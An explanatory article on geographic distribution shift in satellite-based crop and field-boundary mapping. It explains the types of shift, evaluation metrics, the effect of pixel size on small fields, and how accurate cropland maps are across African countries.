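# Geographic Distribution Shift in Satellite and Imaging Models, and Who Bears the Cost of Their Errors

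## What geographic distribution shift is

Geographic distribution shift occurs when people use a model in places that differ from those it was trained on in the images it receives, the outcomes it has to predict, or the relation between the two. "Distribution" is a statistical term for how often each kind of image and answer occurs. The problem is old in machine learning, but it is acute for models that use satellite images, because satellites pass over every country, while the surveys and farm registries that supply the correct answers exist in only some.

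Researchers tend to train models on data-rich regions, often in Western countries, and apply them to data-poor regions, often in the Global South (Zhang, Betti and colleagues, 2026, *OT on the Map*). Accuracy can fall sharply when a model is used in a new region. In *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) found that a crop-mapping model adapted with American labels averaged 65% accuracy at test sites in the United States and 40% at sites in Europe.

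### From image to label

A satellite image is a grid of pixels. Each pixel holds numbers that measure how strongly one square of ground reflects light in several visible and infrared bands. Images from the European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites are free and have pixels 10 metres across in their sharpest bands. The company Planet sells PlanetScope satellite images with pixels about 3 metres across. A one-hectare plot fills about 100 Sentinel-2 pixels or about 1,100 PlanetScope pixels.

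Many crops look alike on any given day, so one image is rarely enough to tell them apart, and crop models usually use a series of images taken through the season. A common way to summarize the series is the normalized difference vegetation index (NDVI), which is near-infrared reflectance minus red reflectance, divided by their sum. NDVI rises as leaves cover the ground and falls as the crop ripens, so its values over a season form a curve of the crop's greenness.

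Training pairs each image or series, x, with a label, y, such as the crop that a surveyor wrote down while standing in the field. Labels that developers treat as correct go by the name of reference data. The model itself is a function f with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it turns x into a guess f(x). A loss function scores the guess against the label; in the simplest version the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over all n training examples as small as it can:

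average training loss = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, calls this average the empirical risk. Users care about the risk itself, which is the expected loss over all the images the model will process in use. The training average is a sound guide to that risk only if the training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as those images, a condition abbreviated "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. The formula doesn't include location. If every example comes from Illinois, training finds parameters that work well for Illinois, and how well they work in Uttar Pradesh depends on how similar the two places are.

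### Three ways in which places differ

For a given place, P(x) is how often each kind of image occurs, P(y) is how often each label occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability that an image x has the label y.

Under *covariate shift*, P(x) differs between places but P(y|x) does not. ("Covariate" is the statistical term for an input.) For example, *Cross Domain Early Crop Mapping using CropSTGAN* (2024) compares maize in Jackson County, Minnesota, with maize in part of Jilin Province, China, where farmers follow a different calendar and the greenness curve differs. Someone who knew both places could identify the crop from either curve, but the model has been trained on only one. Crop varieties, irrigation, fertiliser and other farming inputs, and field structure also alter how a crop looks through a season, according to *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification* (2025).

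*Label shift* is a change in P(y), the proportions of the classes, while each class still looks the same. In the European parcel data used in *DirPA* (Reuss, Gikalo and Körner, 2026), grassland is the largest class in both Germany and Austria. With grassland excluded, the most common class in the German state of Lower Saxony is grain maize, at 22% of parcels, while in Austria woodland and vineyards are the most common, at 13% each.

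A change in crop proportions can cause errors even if each crop looks the same everywhere. Suppose a certain greenness curve appears in 40% of maize fields and 20% of sorghum fields in every region. Where farmers plant the two crops equally often, a field with that curve is maize with probability 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.10), or two thirds. Where sorghum takes up 80% of the fields and maize the rest, the probability falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.16), or one third, so sorghum becomes the better guess. A model trained where the crops are equally common will still label these fields maize in the sorghum district and will be wrong about two thirds of them.

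*Concept shift* is a change in P(y|x), meaning that the same image has a different correct label. Sometimes only the definitions differ. Kolluru and colleagues cite a count of more than sixty regional crop maps whose legends, the lists of classes and what belongs in each, are largely incompatible. If one country's legend puts sown hay meadows under cropland and its neighbour's puts them under grassland, identical images from either side of the border have different correct labels. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of soft drinks, which go by different names across the United States even though the drinks are the same. In farming, what is on the ground can also differ. Closed tree canopy may be forest in one district and cocoa under shade trees in another, and the pixels may look the same at 10-metre resolution.

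These categories overlap. In the sorghum example, P(y|x) changed too, even though each crop's appearance and definition stayed the same and only how common each crop was had changed. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, complained that researchers used one name for several things and several names for one thing, and the confusion persists. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2024), for instance, uses "semantic shift" for both changes in the proportions of labels and changes in the meaning of inputs. In the stricter scheme of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, covariate shift and concept shift each hold one part of the data fixed. They set aside the case in which P(x) and P(y|x) change together, as rare and too hard to solve at the time. There is little reason to expect that case to be rare in satellite images.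 Between the American Midwest and a district of small mixed plots, the farming calendar, the crops and the meaning of "field" may all differ.

The names are still useful because a developer's options depend on the type of shift. Developers can detect covariate shift from unlabelled images, which are plentiful. The textbook remedy is to multiply each training example's loss by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is how common that kind of image is in the new place and q(x) is how common it is in the training data, so that the weighted training data resembles the new place. This fails when q(x) is zero, because there is no training example to weight. *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification* reports failures of this sort, where the training region lacked some of the seasonal patterns found in the target region.

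For label shift the weight is p(y)/q(y), and a developer can estimate p(y) without new labels. The developer measures on the old data how often the model mistakes each class for each other class, counts the model's predictions in the new place, and solves for the class proportions that would have produced those counts. This method requires a fairly accurate model, no new classes, and crops that look the same in both places, which is a strong assumption when the places are two different countries.

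No number of unlabelled images is enough to detect or correct concept shift, because P(x) can be identical in the two places even when every label is different. Someone has to visit the new place and record what is growing there.

### Absent regions, rare regions and the overall score

A region can be missing from the training data or have very few examples in it. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of ten datasets for testing models under realistic shifts, describes both cases in one notation. Each region r has its own distribution of images and labels, and makes up a share q_r of the training data and a different share w_r of the data in actual use. The paper calls the problem domain generalization when the regions in use all have a training share of zero, and subpopulation shift when every region occurs in training but the proportions change. *Robustness to Geographic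 Distribution Shift Using Location Encoders* (Crasto, 2025) uses "geographic distribution shift" only for changed proportions. The broader sense, which includes absent regions, also covers the use of models to map countries that have no labels.

When a region is absent from the training data, nothing in training adjusts the model to fit it, so any accuracy there comes from its resemblance to places that are in the data. Zhang and colleagues found that measures of similarity between countries predicted the loss of accuracy better than geographic distance did.

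A rare region has only a small effect on training. If it supplies 5% of the training examples, cutting its error by ten percentage points lowers the average training error by half a point. Cutting the error in the other 95% by a little over half a point has the same effect. When an adjustment helps one region and hurts the other, training will therefore nearly always favor the common region. Crasto describes two ways for this to go wrong. The model can underfit the features that matter in the rare region, or overfit an accidental feature of the common one.

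The same arithmetic governs the scores that developers publish. If e_r is the error rate in region r and w_r is that region's share of the images, then

overall error = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … , with the shares adding up to 1.

A model with 90% accuracy in region A and 50% in region B has an overall accuracy of 88% on a test set with 95% of its images from A (0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 50%). If an agency then uses the model in a programme where half the images come from B, overall accuracy falls to 70% (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50%), even though the model's parameters haven't changed. B's share of the errors rises from about a fifth to five sixths. Neither overall figure is useful to a farmer in B, where accuracy was 50% all along, no better than a coin flip on a yes-or-no question such as "is this cropland?" This is the reason for reporting worst-region accuracy beside the average.

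The shares of A and B can be measured by area or by number of farms, and the choice changes the model's overall accuracy. Suppose A has 1,000 farms of 100 hectares and B has 50,000 farms of one hectare. By area, B is a third of the total and accuracy is 77%. By number of farms, B is 98% of the total and accuracy is 51%. Both figures are correct, but a ministry estimating the national harvest probably wants the one by area, while an aid programme deciding about households should want the one by number of farms.

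### Precision, recall, F1 and R²

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the model gets right, is a poor measure when the class of interest is uncommon. Imagine 1,000 fields of which 100 grow maize. A model labels 80 fields as maize and is right about 60 of them. Its *precision*, the share of its detections that are right, is 60/80, or 75%. Its *recall*, the share of the true maize fields that it found, is 60/100, or 60%. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the two:

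F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

That comes to 0.67 here. Accuracy is 94%, because 20 of the thousand fields are false detections and 40 are missed. A model that never labelled a field as maize would have 90% accuracy and a recall of zero.

When there are many crops, researchers often report macro-F1, the unweighted mean of the F1 scores of all classes, so that a rare crop counts as much as a common one. The Indian fields in Goyal, Sar and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping*, grow twelve crops, with wheat on 52% of the fields and coriander on 0.4%. A model that never predicts coriander loses 0.4 percentage points of accuracy but a twelfth of the attainable macro-F1.

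Yields and household wealth are quantities, not classes, and the usual score for them is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the true values from their mean)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that always guesses the mean of the test region has an R² of 0. A model that does worse than guessing the mean scores below 0. Most of the methods compared in *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) did so when estimating evapotranspiration, the water that soil and plants give off to the air. R² also depends on how varied the test region is. If a model predicts crop yields with a typical error of half a tonne per hectare, it scores 0.75 where yields have a standard deviation of one tonne and 0 where the standard deviation is half a tonne. A low R² in a new country may therefore reflect larger errors or just more uniform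 yields.

### Foundation models and embeddings

Satellite images are abundant but labels are scarce, so many developers now do most of the training without labels. A *geospatial foundation model* is a large model pretrained on unlabelled satellite images and then adapted to particular tasks. In masked autoencoding, a common form of pretraining, developers hide parts of each image, an encoder compresses what remains, and a decoder predicts the hidden parts. *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) explains that developers discard the decoder after pretraining and keep the encoder. They then train a small new component on labelled examples of the task. The model that Kolluru and colleagues tested is of this type. NASA and IBM pretrained its encoder, Prithvi-EO-2.0, on a global archive of images with 30-metre pixels, and its crop-mapping version then learned from about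 5,000 labelled samples, all from the United States.

The encoder's output is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises an image or a location. Some developers now publish the embeddings, so users don't have to run the model or download the images. Google DeepMind's AlphaEarth Foundations provides 64 numbers for each 10-metre cell of land in each year since 2017. Someone with a few hundred labelled fields can fit a simple classifier to those numbers on an ordinary computer.

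Pretraining on data from the whole world should help with covariate shift, because the encoder will already have processed images of maize in Jilin. It helps much less with concept shift, because matching embeddings to crop names still depends on labels from the places where people collected them. The overview *Earth Embeddings* (Stewart, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports results consistent with this. In US tests on crop yields, tillage and cover crops, the AlphaEarth embeddings were competitive when researchers trained and scored models in the same area, but less reliable when they applied the models elsewhere.

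## Small fields and the size of a pixel

Neither pretraining on the whole world nor collecting more labels solves the problem of fields that are too small for the image. In much of Asia and Africa, a field is a few tens of metres across, or a few pixels in a free satellite image. Part of the problem is covariate shift, since a model trained in France or Iowa has learned mostly from large fields. But part of it is the resolution of the images, which would remain a limit even if every training label came from the same district as the fields to be mapped.

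The world has about 571 million farms, about 85% of them under 2 hectares, according to *The State of Food and Agriculture 2025*, by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). More than half of all farms are in India and China. The median farm covers 0.6 hectares in lower-middle-income countries and 13.5 hectares in high-income ones. But farms under 2 hectares cover only about 9% of agricultural land, so mistakes on them have little effect on accuracy measured by area.

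Fields are smaller still, because many farmers work several plots. *The first global agricultural field boundary map at 10m resolution* (2026) points out that nobody knows how many fields there are, but local samples give an idea of their size. The fields that Rufin, Wang and colleagues studied in northern Mozambique in *Taking it further* (2023) had a median size of 0.06 hectares, or about six Sentinel-2 pixels.

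### From polygon to pixels and back

A field boundary map consists of polygons, each outlining one field. Most models that make these maps work on pixels, so developers have to convert polygons to pixels for training and pixels back to polygons afterwards. *Fields of The World*, a tutorial by Corley, Kerner and colleagues (2026), describes the usual steps.

Developers first rasterize the surveyed polygons by laying the pixel grid over them and labelling each pixel as field interior, field boundary or background. They then train a U-Net, a neural network that assigns a class to every pixel of an image, to predict these labels. For a new image, the U-Net produces a mask, which is a grid of predicted classes. Software removes specks from the mask and groups interior pixels that touch one another. Each group becomes one polygon, and only the boundary pixels keep neighbouring fields separate.

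Suppose a square field of 0.25 hectares, 50 metres on each side, lines up perfectly with the grid and its outermost ring of pixels gets the boundary label.

| Pixel size | Pixels covering the field | Interior pixels left | Area left | Overlap with the true field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5 × 5 | 3 × 3 | 0.09 ha | 36% |
| 5 m | 10 × 10 | 8 × 8 | 0.16 ha | 64% |
| 3 m | about 17 × 17 | about 15 × 15 | 0.20 ha | 81% |

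The last column is the *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the area two shapes share divided by the area they cover together. Researchers commonly count a field as found if a predicted polygon overlaps it with an IoU above 50%. At 10 metres, a model could therefore label all 25 pixels correctly and still fail to find this field, unless the software expands the outline again afterwards. Under the same assumptions, the smallest square field that passes is about 0.47 hectares at 10 metres and 0.04 hectares at 3 metres. Shape also matters, because a strip 20 metres wide and 125 metres long has the same area as the square but is only two pixels wide at 10 metres, so it has no interior.

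The 10-metre figure agrees well with practice. In *Delineate Anything Flow*, Lavreniuk, Kussul and colleagues (2025) inspected maps of an area of small, fragmented fields in western Ukraine and put the smallest reliably outlined field at about 0.5 hectares for Sentinel-2 and at 0.3 hectares for PlanetScope. The PlanetScope figure is far above the geometric minimum, so something other than pixel size must set the limit at 3 metres.

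Real fields don't line up with the pixel grid, so neighbouring fields can merge. The ridge or footpath between two plots may be less than a metre wide. A 10-metre pixel that straddles it contains mostly crop from both sides, and its reflectance is a blend of the two. Labelling such pixels as boundary shrinks both fields and removes the smallest ones entirely, while labelling them as interior joins the two fields in the training data. The same blended pixels occur when the model makes predictions. A single gap in the predicted boundary leaves an unbroken path of interior pixels between two plots, and the software returns one polygon for both. A handful of gaps can merge a block of twenty plots into one field.

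### Why overlap can look good while the fields are wrong

If a model merges two equal fields into one polygon, pixel IoU can still be close to 100%, because nearly every pixel of cropland is in the right class. But each true field has an IoU of only 50% with the merged polygon, which doesn't exceed the threshold, so scoring by field gives two missed fields and one false one.

*Panoptic quality* (PQ) is a score that takes account of such mistakes. It is the product of two parts:

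recognition quality = 2 × matched / (2 × matched + false + missed)

segmentation quality = average IoU of the matched fields

Recognition quality is the F1 score for detecting whole fields. Segmentation quality measures how well the outlines fit, counting only the fields the model found.

Suppose a village has ten fields of equal size. The model finds four of them, with outlines that sit inside the true ones and cover 80% of their area. It merges the other six into three pairs. There are four matches, three false polygons and six missed fields, so recognition quality is 8 / (8 + 3 + 6), or 47%. Segmentation quality is 80%, so PQ is about 38%, while pixel IoU is 92%.

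In tests, models have scored much better on pixels than on whole fields. *PRUE* (Muhawenayo, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models for outlining fields from Sentinel-2 images, and its own improved U-Net had a pixel IoU of 76% but an F1 score of 47% for whole fields. The contrast is sharper in Lavreniuk and colleagues' results from the Vinnytsia region of Ukraine. With 10-metre Sentinel-2 images, their model's cropland map had an IoU of 88% with the reference map, but its recall for the smallest quarter of fields was 10%. With PlanetScope images, the IoU rose by only about five points, while the recall rose to 69%.

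Merging fields on a map has little effect on an estimate of total cropland, but it makes the map useless for checking a subsidy claim, because the claim is for one farmer's parcel.

### The Fields of the Planet experiment

Comparisons between satellites are usually confounded because the studies use different places, labels and models. *Fields of the Planet* (Corley, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) changed the images but kept the same field polygons, split between training and test data, U-Net, training procedure and polygon-extraction software. It used the Fields of The World dataset, which has about 1.6 million field polygons in 24 countries and pairs each location with Sentinel-2 images from the planting and harvest seasons. For 94.5% of those images, it added a PlanetScope image of the same place and season. The polygons come from land registries and labelling campaigns and were not traced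 on the 10-metre Sentinel-2 images, so they contain detail that a finer grid can preserve.

Before training the models, the researchers rasterized the true polygons at each resolution, turned the pixels back into polygons and counted how many fields remained separate. This count is the rasterization limit, the most that a model trained on such labels could be expected to recover. The researchers then trained the models and scored them against the original polygons. The table gives both sets of results, along with a control in which they doubled the number of pixels on each side of the Sentinel-2 images and retrained the model.

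| Field size | Fields recoverable from labels, 10 m | Fields recoverable from labels, 3 m | PQ, Sentinel-2 | PQ, Sentinel-2 enlarged | PQ, PlanetScope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 ha | 7.5% | 88.3% | 5.8 | 11.8 | 15.7 |
| 0.5 to 2 ha | 73.6% | 99.2% | 25.3 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| 2 ha or more | 96.6% | 98.1% | 33.8 | 36.1 | 52.0 |

Across fields of all sizes, PQ rose from 21.0 with Sentinel-2 to 35.5 with PlanetScope. A larger network raised the Sentinel-2 score only to 24.2, which didn't make up for the coarser images. The average distance between predicted and true boundaries fell from 18.6 metres with Sentinel-2 to 7.4 metres with PlanetScope. These averages cover only matched fields, and the Sentinel-2 model matched none in Portugal, so its average leaves that country out.

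Enlarging the Sentinel-2 images adds no new information about the ground, yet it accounts for about 60% of PlanetScope's advantage on fields under half a hectare. The worked example suggests why, since the boundary takes up less of the field on a 5-metre grid and leaves 64% of its area instead of 36%. On fields of 2 hectares or more, enlarging accounts for only about an eighth of the advantage. Much of the trouble with small fields at 10 metres therefore comes from the grid that developers choose for labels and predictions, and changing it requires only computing time. Lavreniuk and colleagues reached a similar view in Ukraine and recommend interpolated Sentinel-2 images where commercial ones are inaccessible. However, enlarging did not make the boundaries in *Fields of the Planet* more accurate. The error for matched fields was 28.0 metres, worse than before, perhaps partly because more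 of the difficult fields now counted as matches.

Images at 3-metre resolution don't solve the problem either. The labels preserve 88.3% of small fields at that resolution, but the model's PQ on them is still only 15.7. PQ and the share of recoverable fields are different measures, but so large a gap means that most of the remaining failures come from the model, the images or quirks in the labels. In Portugal and Germany, for instance, some registered boundaries have no visible edge on the ground. Two owners may sow adjoining plots as one field, and a satellite image can't show the boundary between them.

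### What the experiment leaves open

The headline scores are averages over Cambodia, South Africa and eight European countries (Belgium, Croatia, Germany, Latvia, Lithuania, Portugal, Slovenia and Sweden). Cambodia is the closest of the ten to the smallholder farming of South and Southeast Asia, and PlanetScope's lead over the larger Sentinel-2 model there was only 1.7 points of PQ, compared with an average of 14.3 points across 23 regions. One country is not enough to draw a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason not to assume that finer images will help Asian smallholders as much as they help the average European farmer.

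Corley, Robinson and colleagues excluded Kenya because surveyors had labelled only some of the fields in each image. A polygon predicted on unlabelled land there could be a mistake or a real field that nobody recorded, and the score is the same either way. The regional comparison also omits India, which has 29% of the world's farms. Labelled fields cover only about 1% of the pixels there.

The experiment also did not test transfer to new countries, because the final models trained on other images from the countries where they were tested. A side experiment gives some idea of how much accuracy drops in new countries. With PlanetScope images, the F1 score for whole fields was 45.2 when the training set included all available countries and 37.4 when it left out several of the test countries. The smaller training set also had fewer examples, which probably explains some of that drop of about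 eight points. Using coarser Sentinel-2 images lowered the score by about ten points, to 34.9 by the same procedure.

Unlike Sentinel-2 images, PlanetScope images normally require a purchase or a place in a licensed programme. The researchers got theirs through Planet's education and research programme and could not republish them, so they released image identifiers and download code instead. Their trained models carry a non-commercial licence. An agricultural ministry that wanted to repeat the work across a whole country would have to negotiate its own access to the images.

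The data are weighted toward Europe, and they show that small fields are a physical difficulty in rich countries too. About two thirds of the fields in the rasterization test were under half a hectare, and the researchers' examples of merged neighbouring fields come from Belgium, Latvia and Lithuania. In a map that Corley, Kerner and colleagues describe, the median predicted polygon is 0.28 hectares in Switzerland and 0.06 hectares in Rwanda. Because so few small fields survive at 10-metre resolution, the Rwandan figure may reflect fragments and shrunken outlines as much as actual plots.

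### Smallholder fields in India

A study from India adds the direct evidence on smallholders that *Fields of the Planet* mostly lacks. Wang, Waldner and Lobell (2022), in *Unlocking large-scale crop field delineation in smallholder farming systems with transfer learning*, pretrained a network on French fields, with a median size of 1.3 hectares, then adapted it to Indian fields, with a median of 0.24 hectares. To save labour, annotators outlined only a few fields in each Indian image, and training ignored the rest. The median IoU on Indian test fields was 0.86 with Airbus satellite images and 0.72 with PlanetScope images.

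These scores are not comparable with a PQ of 15.7, although they look far better. A median IoU over selected fields does not count false polygons on the unlabelled land between them, and half of the fields may score far below the median.

Pixel size doesn't explain the difference between the two Indian results either. The best Airbus result came from images reduced to 4.5-metre pixels, about as coarse as the PlanetScope mosaics used. The Airbus images were sharper, and the source of the labels may also have favoured them. Lavreniuk and colleagues found a similar difference in Ukraine, where Maxar images reduced to 3-metre pixels gave a recall of 75% for the smallest fields, against 69% for PlanetScope at the same pixel size. A product's stated resolution is therefore only a rough guide to how small a field someone can map with it.

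The Indian study also used a simple way to reduce the shift between countries: shrinking the French images before pretraining, which made the network transfer better. A typical French field in the study is about 2.3 times as wide as an Indian one, and a network can learn a field's size only in pixels, so shrinking the images by roughly that factor makes the fields look similar in size. According to the published version of the study, pretraining in France also cut the number of Indian labels needed by a factor of five to ten, though local labels were still necessary.

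When crop maps make errors on small fields, they tend to miss crops that are there. *Satellite-based Rabi rice paddy field mapping in India* (2025) covers Telangana, a state where the average field is 0.16 hectares. On fields under 0.2 hectares, the classifier missed rice 472 times and reported rice where there was none 35 times. Such errors lead a map to understate how much rice the state grows, and the farmers missing from it are mostly those with the least land.

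## Finding cropland where it is scarce or mixed with other land

Agencies that monitor harvests from satellites usually begin with a crop mask, a map that labels each pixel as cropland or other land. They then average NDVI or another measure over the cropland pixels to judge how the season is going, so errors in the mask affect all their later estimates. Small fields cause some of these errors. Others would remain even if every image were perfectly sharp, because cropland takes up a much larger share of the land in some regions than in others, and because it looks different where farmers mix crops, rest their fields or plant under trees.

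### How scarcity lowers precision

Let π be the share of land that is cropland, R the map's recall, and F its *false-positive rate*, which is the share of other land that the map wrongly shows as cropland. Correct detections then cover πR of all the land, and false ones cover (1 − π)F. Precision is the correct detections divided by all detections:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The table applies this formula to a map with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05.

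| Share of land cropped | Correct detections, share of all land | False detections, share of all land | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 3% | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 8% | 4.5% | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 2% | 1.6% | 4.9% | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.95 |

The map distinguishes cropland from other land equally well in all three rows, so this is a pure case of label shift. Where only 2% of the land is cropped, there is 49 times as much other land as cropland, so the 5% of other land wrongly mapped as cropland covers a larger area than the 80% of cropland mapped correctly. Accuracy rises even as precision falls sharply, because nearly all the land is now other land, which the map classifies correctly 95% of the time. The estimate of total cropland goes from slightly too low (35% of the land instead of 40%) to more than three times too high (6.5% instead of 2%). The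 map would need a false-positive rate of about 0.15% to reach a precision of 0.91 in the last row.

Any rare class has this problem. *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation* (2026) reports an overall accuracy of 99%, but a precision of 82% for tree crops, so nearly a fifth of what the map shows as tree crops is something else. (Remote-sensing papers often call precision "user's accuracy" and recall "producer's accuracy".)

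In practice the false-positive rate also varies by place. Grassland that turns green with the same rains as a millet field is harder to tell from it than bare desert is. The formula therefore gives the effect of scarcity alone, and results for a country with little cropland may be better or worse than it predicts, depending on what covers the rest of the land.

### Eleven maps in eight countries

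Kerner, Nakalembe and colleagues (2023), in *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, compared 11 public maps on 3,386 reference points in eight countries. The maps' pixels ranged from 10 metres to 1 kilometre across. At least two trained annotators looked at monthly satellite images of each point from the growing season and decided whether anyone was sowing, growing or harvesting a crop there. The annotators didn't know what the maps showed, and the researchers discarded points on which the annotators disagreed.

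The next table orders the countries by the share of reference points that were cropland. The scores are averages over the 11 maps and a twelfth map that the researchers made by majority vote.

| Country | Points | Cropland points | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 107 | 43 (40%) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Tanzania | 1,201 | 431 (36%) | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
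| Togo | 182 | 51 (28%) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Malawi | 154 | 31 (20%) | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Uganda | 233 | 26 (11%) | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Kenya | 573 | 36 (6%) | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Zambia | 489 | 20 (4%) | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Mali | 447 | 10 (2%) | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

From the top of the table to the bottom, precision tends to fall and accuracy tends to rise, as the formula predicts. Rwanda has the lowest accuracy of the eight countries but the highest F1 score.

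WorldCover, a global map from the European Space Agency (ESA), had a precision of 0.94 in Tanzania and 0.61 in Zambia, although its recall was higher in Zambia. Putting these scores and the share of cropland points into the formula gives a false-positive rate of roughly 2% in both countries, so the map was about as likely to mistake other land for cropland in either one. Its precision was lower in Zambia almost entirely because cropland is scarcer there, which leaves far more other land that the map could mislabel.

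In Mali, the extreme case, the land-cover map from the mapping company Esri showed no cropland at any of the reference points, yet its accuracy was about 97%, the highest of any map. Its precision, recall and F1 score were all zero. Mali's scores are also the least certain, because they depend on only ten cropland points, even though the researchers sampled greener land more heavily there to find more cropland. Mali's mean F1 score was 0.21, with a standard error of 0.22. The general result doesn't depend on Mali, though, since the mean F1 score was below 0.7 in every country except Rwanda.

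Fewer than 0.5% of pixels in each country were classified as cropland by all 11 maps. But unanimity among 11 maps is a very strict test. If each map found 70% of the cropland and their errors were independent, all 11 would agree on only 2% of it (0.7¹¹). Near-even splits are better evidence of confusion. In Rwanda, the maps split five to six on 24% of all pixels, and in Malawi and Togo on about 17%.

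These disagreements matter to anyone who uses the maps as masks. All the maps assigned the same label to 61% of Kenya's pixels, almost always "not cropland". Yet when Kerner and colleagues used each map in turn to select pixels for a national NDVI curve, the curves differed more in Kenya than in any other country studied. Two analysts with the same satellite data could therefore judge the same season differently because they used different masks.

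### Fallow land, mixed crops and trees

Scarcity explains low precision but not low recall, because R in the formula doesn't depend on π. WorldCover's recall ranged from 0.34 in Kenya to 0.83 in Malawi. Either the cropland itself looks different in the two countries, or the map's definition of "cropland" differed from the annotators'.

Some of the disagreement between maps comes from how they define cropland. WorldCover counts annual crops as cropland but classifies coffee, orchards and other woody crops as trees or shrubs. GFSAD, a 30-metre map of global cropland, includes plantations and fallow land. GLAD, another 30-metre map, excludes woody crops and shifting cultivation, in which farmers clear a plot, use it for a few years and move on. A coffee grove is therefore cropland on one map and tree cover on another, a concept shift caused entirely by definitions.

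The reference points used a different definition, active cropland in a given year, so a map lost precision when it correctly showed a fallow field as cropland. Across the eight countries, Kerner and colleagues found a mean precision of 0.51 for GFSAD and 0.72 for WorldCover. Part of that difference may come from fallow land and plantations that GFSAD was meant to include. GFSAD also represents 2015, about four years before most of the reference labels, and some fields will have changed by then.

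Mixed farmland would be hard to map even if the legends were rewritten, because most crop maps rely on the seasonal rise and fall in greenness, and mixed farming weakens that signal. Suppose a crop's NDVI climbs from 0.2 at planting to 0.7 at its peak, a swing of 0.5, while evergreen trees beside it stay at 0.7 all year. If the trees cover 60% of a pixel, the pixel's NDVI goes from about 0.5 to 0.7, a swing of only 0.2. (This assumes NDVI blends in proportion to area, which is close enough here.) Natural woodland with some seasonal grass can produce much the same curve. A model trained on open fields is therefore unlikely to label such a pixel as cropland, and sharper images help only if they can separate the trees from the crop.

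Intercropping, the practice of growing two or more crops in one plot, can hide the sharp drop in the curve that usually marks a harvest. If a farmer plants beans and cassava together, the cassava keeps the plot green long after the bean harvest. Fallow land has no sowing or harvest, and in a single year's images it may be indistinguishable from grassland. Identifying it requires images from earlier years that show someone farming the field.

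Tree crops are the hardest crops to separate from natural vegetation. *PlantationBench* (Tsao and Lobell, 2025) reports that satellite land-cover maps fail to distinguish planted trees from natural forest, and that earlier efforts to map plantations left out smallholder farms. Coffee and cocoa plots can therefore be mistaken for forest in checks under European Union deforestation rules.

With enough local data, researchers can sometimes separate the mixtures. In Uganda, Abdel-Rahman (2026) first mapped Robusta coffee from Sentinel-2 images, then estimated what each coffee pixel contained by treating its spectrum as a weighted sum of reference spectra and solving for the weights. The reference spectra came from ground measurements of coffee under trees, coffee with banana and coffee in full sun. Accuracy was 91.3%, 88.5% and 91.2%, respectively. The three systems can therefore be distinguished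 in 10-metre images of one landscape, but Ugandan reference spectra may not work in Ethiopia or Vietnam, where the shade trees, the soils and the coffee itself may differ.

### Pixel size explains little of the difference between maps

Kerner and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a map's pixel size and how well it identified cropland, whereas finer pixels should clearly help if small fields were the main obstacle. The correlation between pixel size and mean F1 score was −0.18, where −1 would mean that scores fall in perfect step as pixels get coarser. Without the two coarsest maps, the correlation was +0.26, so coarser maps did slightly better. Neither figure means much with so few maps, which also differ in method, year and definition.

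GLAD, with 30-metre pixels, and WorldCover, with 10-metre pixels, both had a mean F1 score of 0.65. Two other 10-metre maps, Esri's and Google's Dynamic World, scored 0.43 and 0.34. Kerner and colleagues point out that these two are the only maps in the comparison made without information about change through the season, because their models classify one image at a time.

A test of the AlphaEarth embeddings supports that explanation. Brown and colleagues used the same African reference points to compare the embeddings with other ways of summarising satellite data. AlphaEarth did best, followed by seasonal curves fitted to 30-metre Landsat images. The researchers took the Landsat result as a sign that seasonal timing matters more than resolution for this task. They pooled the eight countries and used 400 of the points for training, so their scores can't be compared directly with those of the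 11 maps.

This is consistent with the finding that 3-metre images help a great deal with outlining fields, since a map that merges two plots still labels the same points as cropland. The comparison may also understate the value of fine pixels, because the points on which annotators disagreed were probably often at field edges or in mixed plots. Pixel size seems to matter more for detecting change. In *Historical mapping of fragmented cropland in Africa*, Ou, Shi and colleagues (2025) reported an accuracy of 71.9% for new cropland and 53.3% for lost cropland in the Copperbelt of the Democratic Republic of Congo. They think 30-metre pixels were too coarse for small fields scattered among suburban houses.

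### Maps published since the comparison

*Comparison and Independent Validation of Global High-resolution Remote Sensing Cropland Extent Products*, by Hao, Chen and colleagues, is the largest recent evaluation and comes from the FAO. It checked seven global maps against more than 30,000 samples. The best overall was WorldCereal, a 10-metre ESA map, with an accuracy of 87% and, for cropland, a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.71. All seven maps agreed on 32% of potential cropland. This figure is not comparable with the 0.5% in Africa because it involves fewer maps and excludes land that hardly any map showed as cropland.

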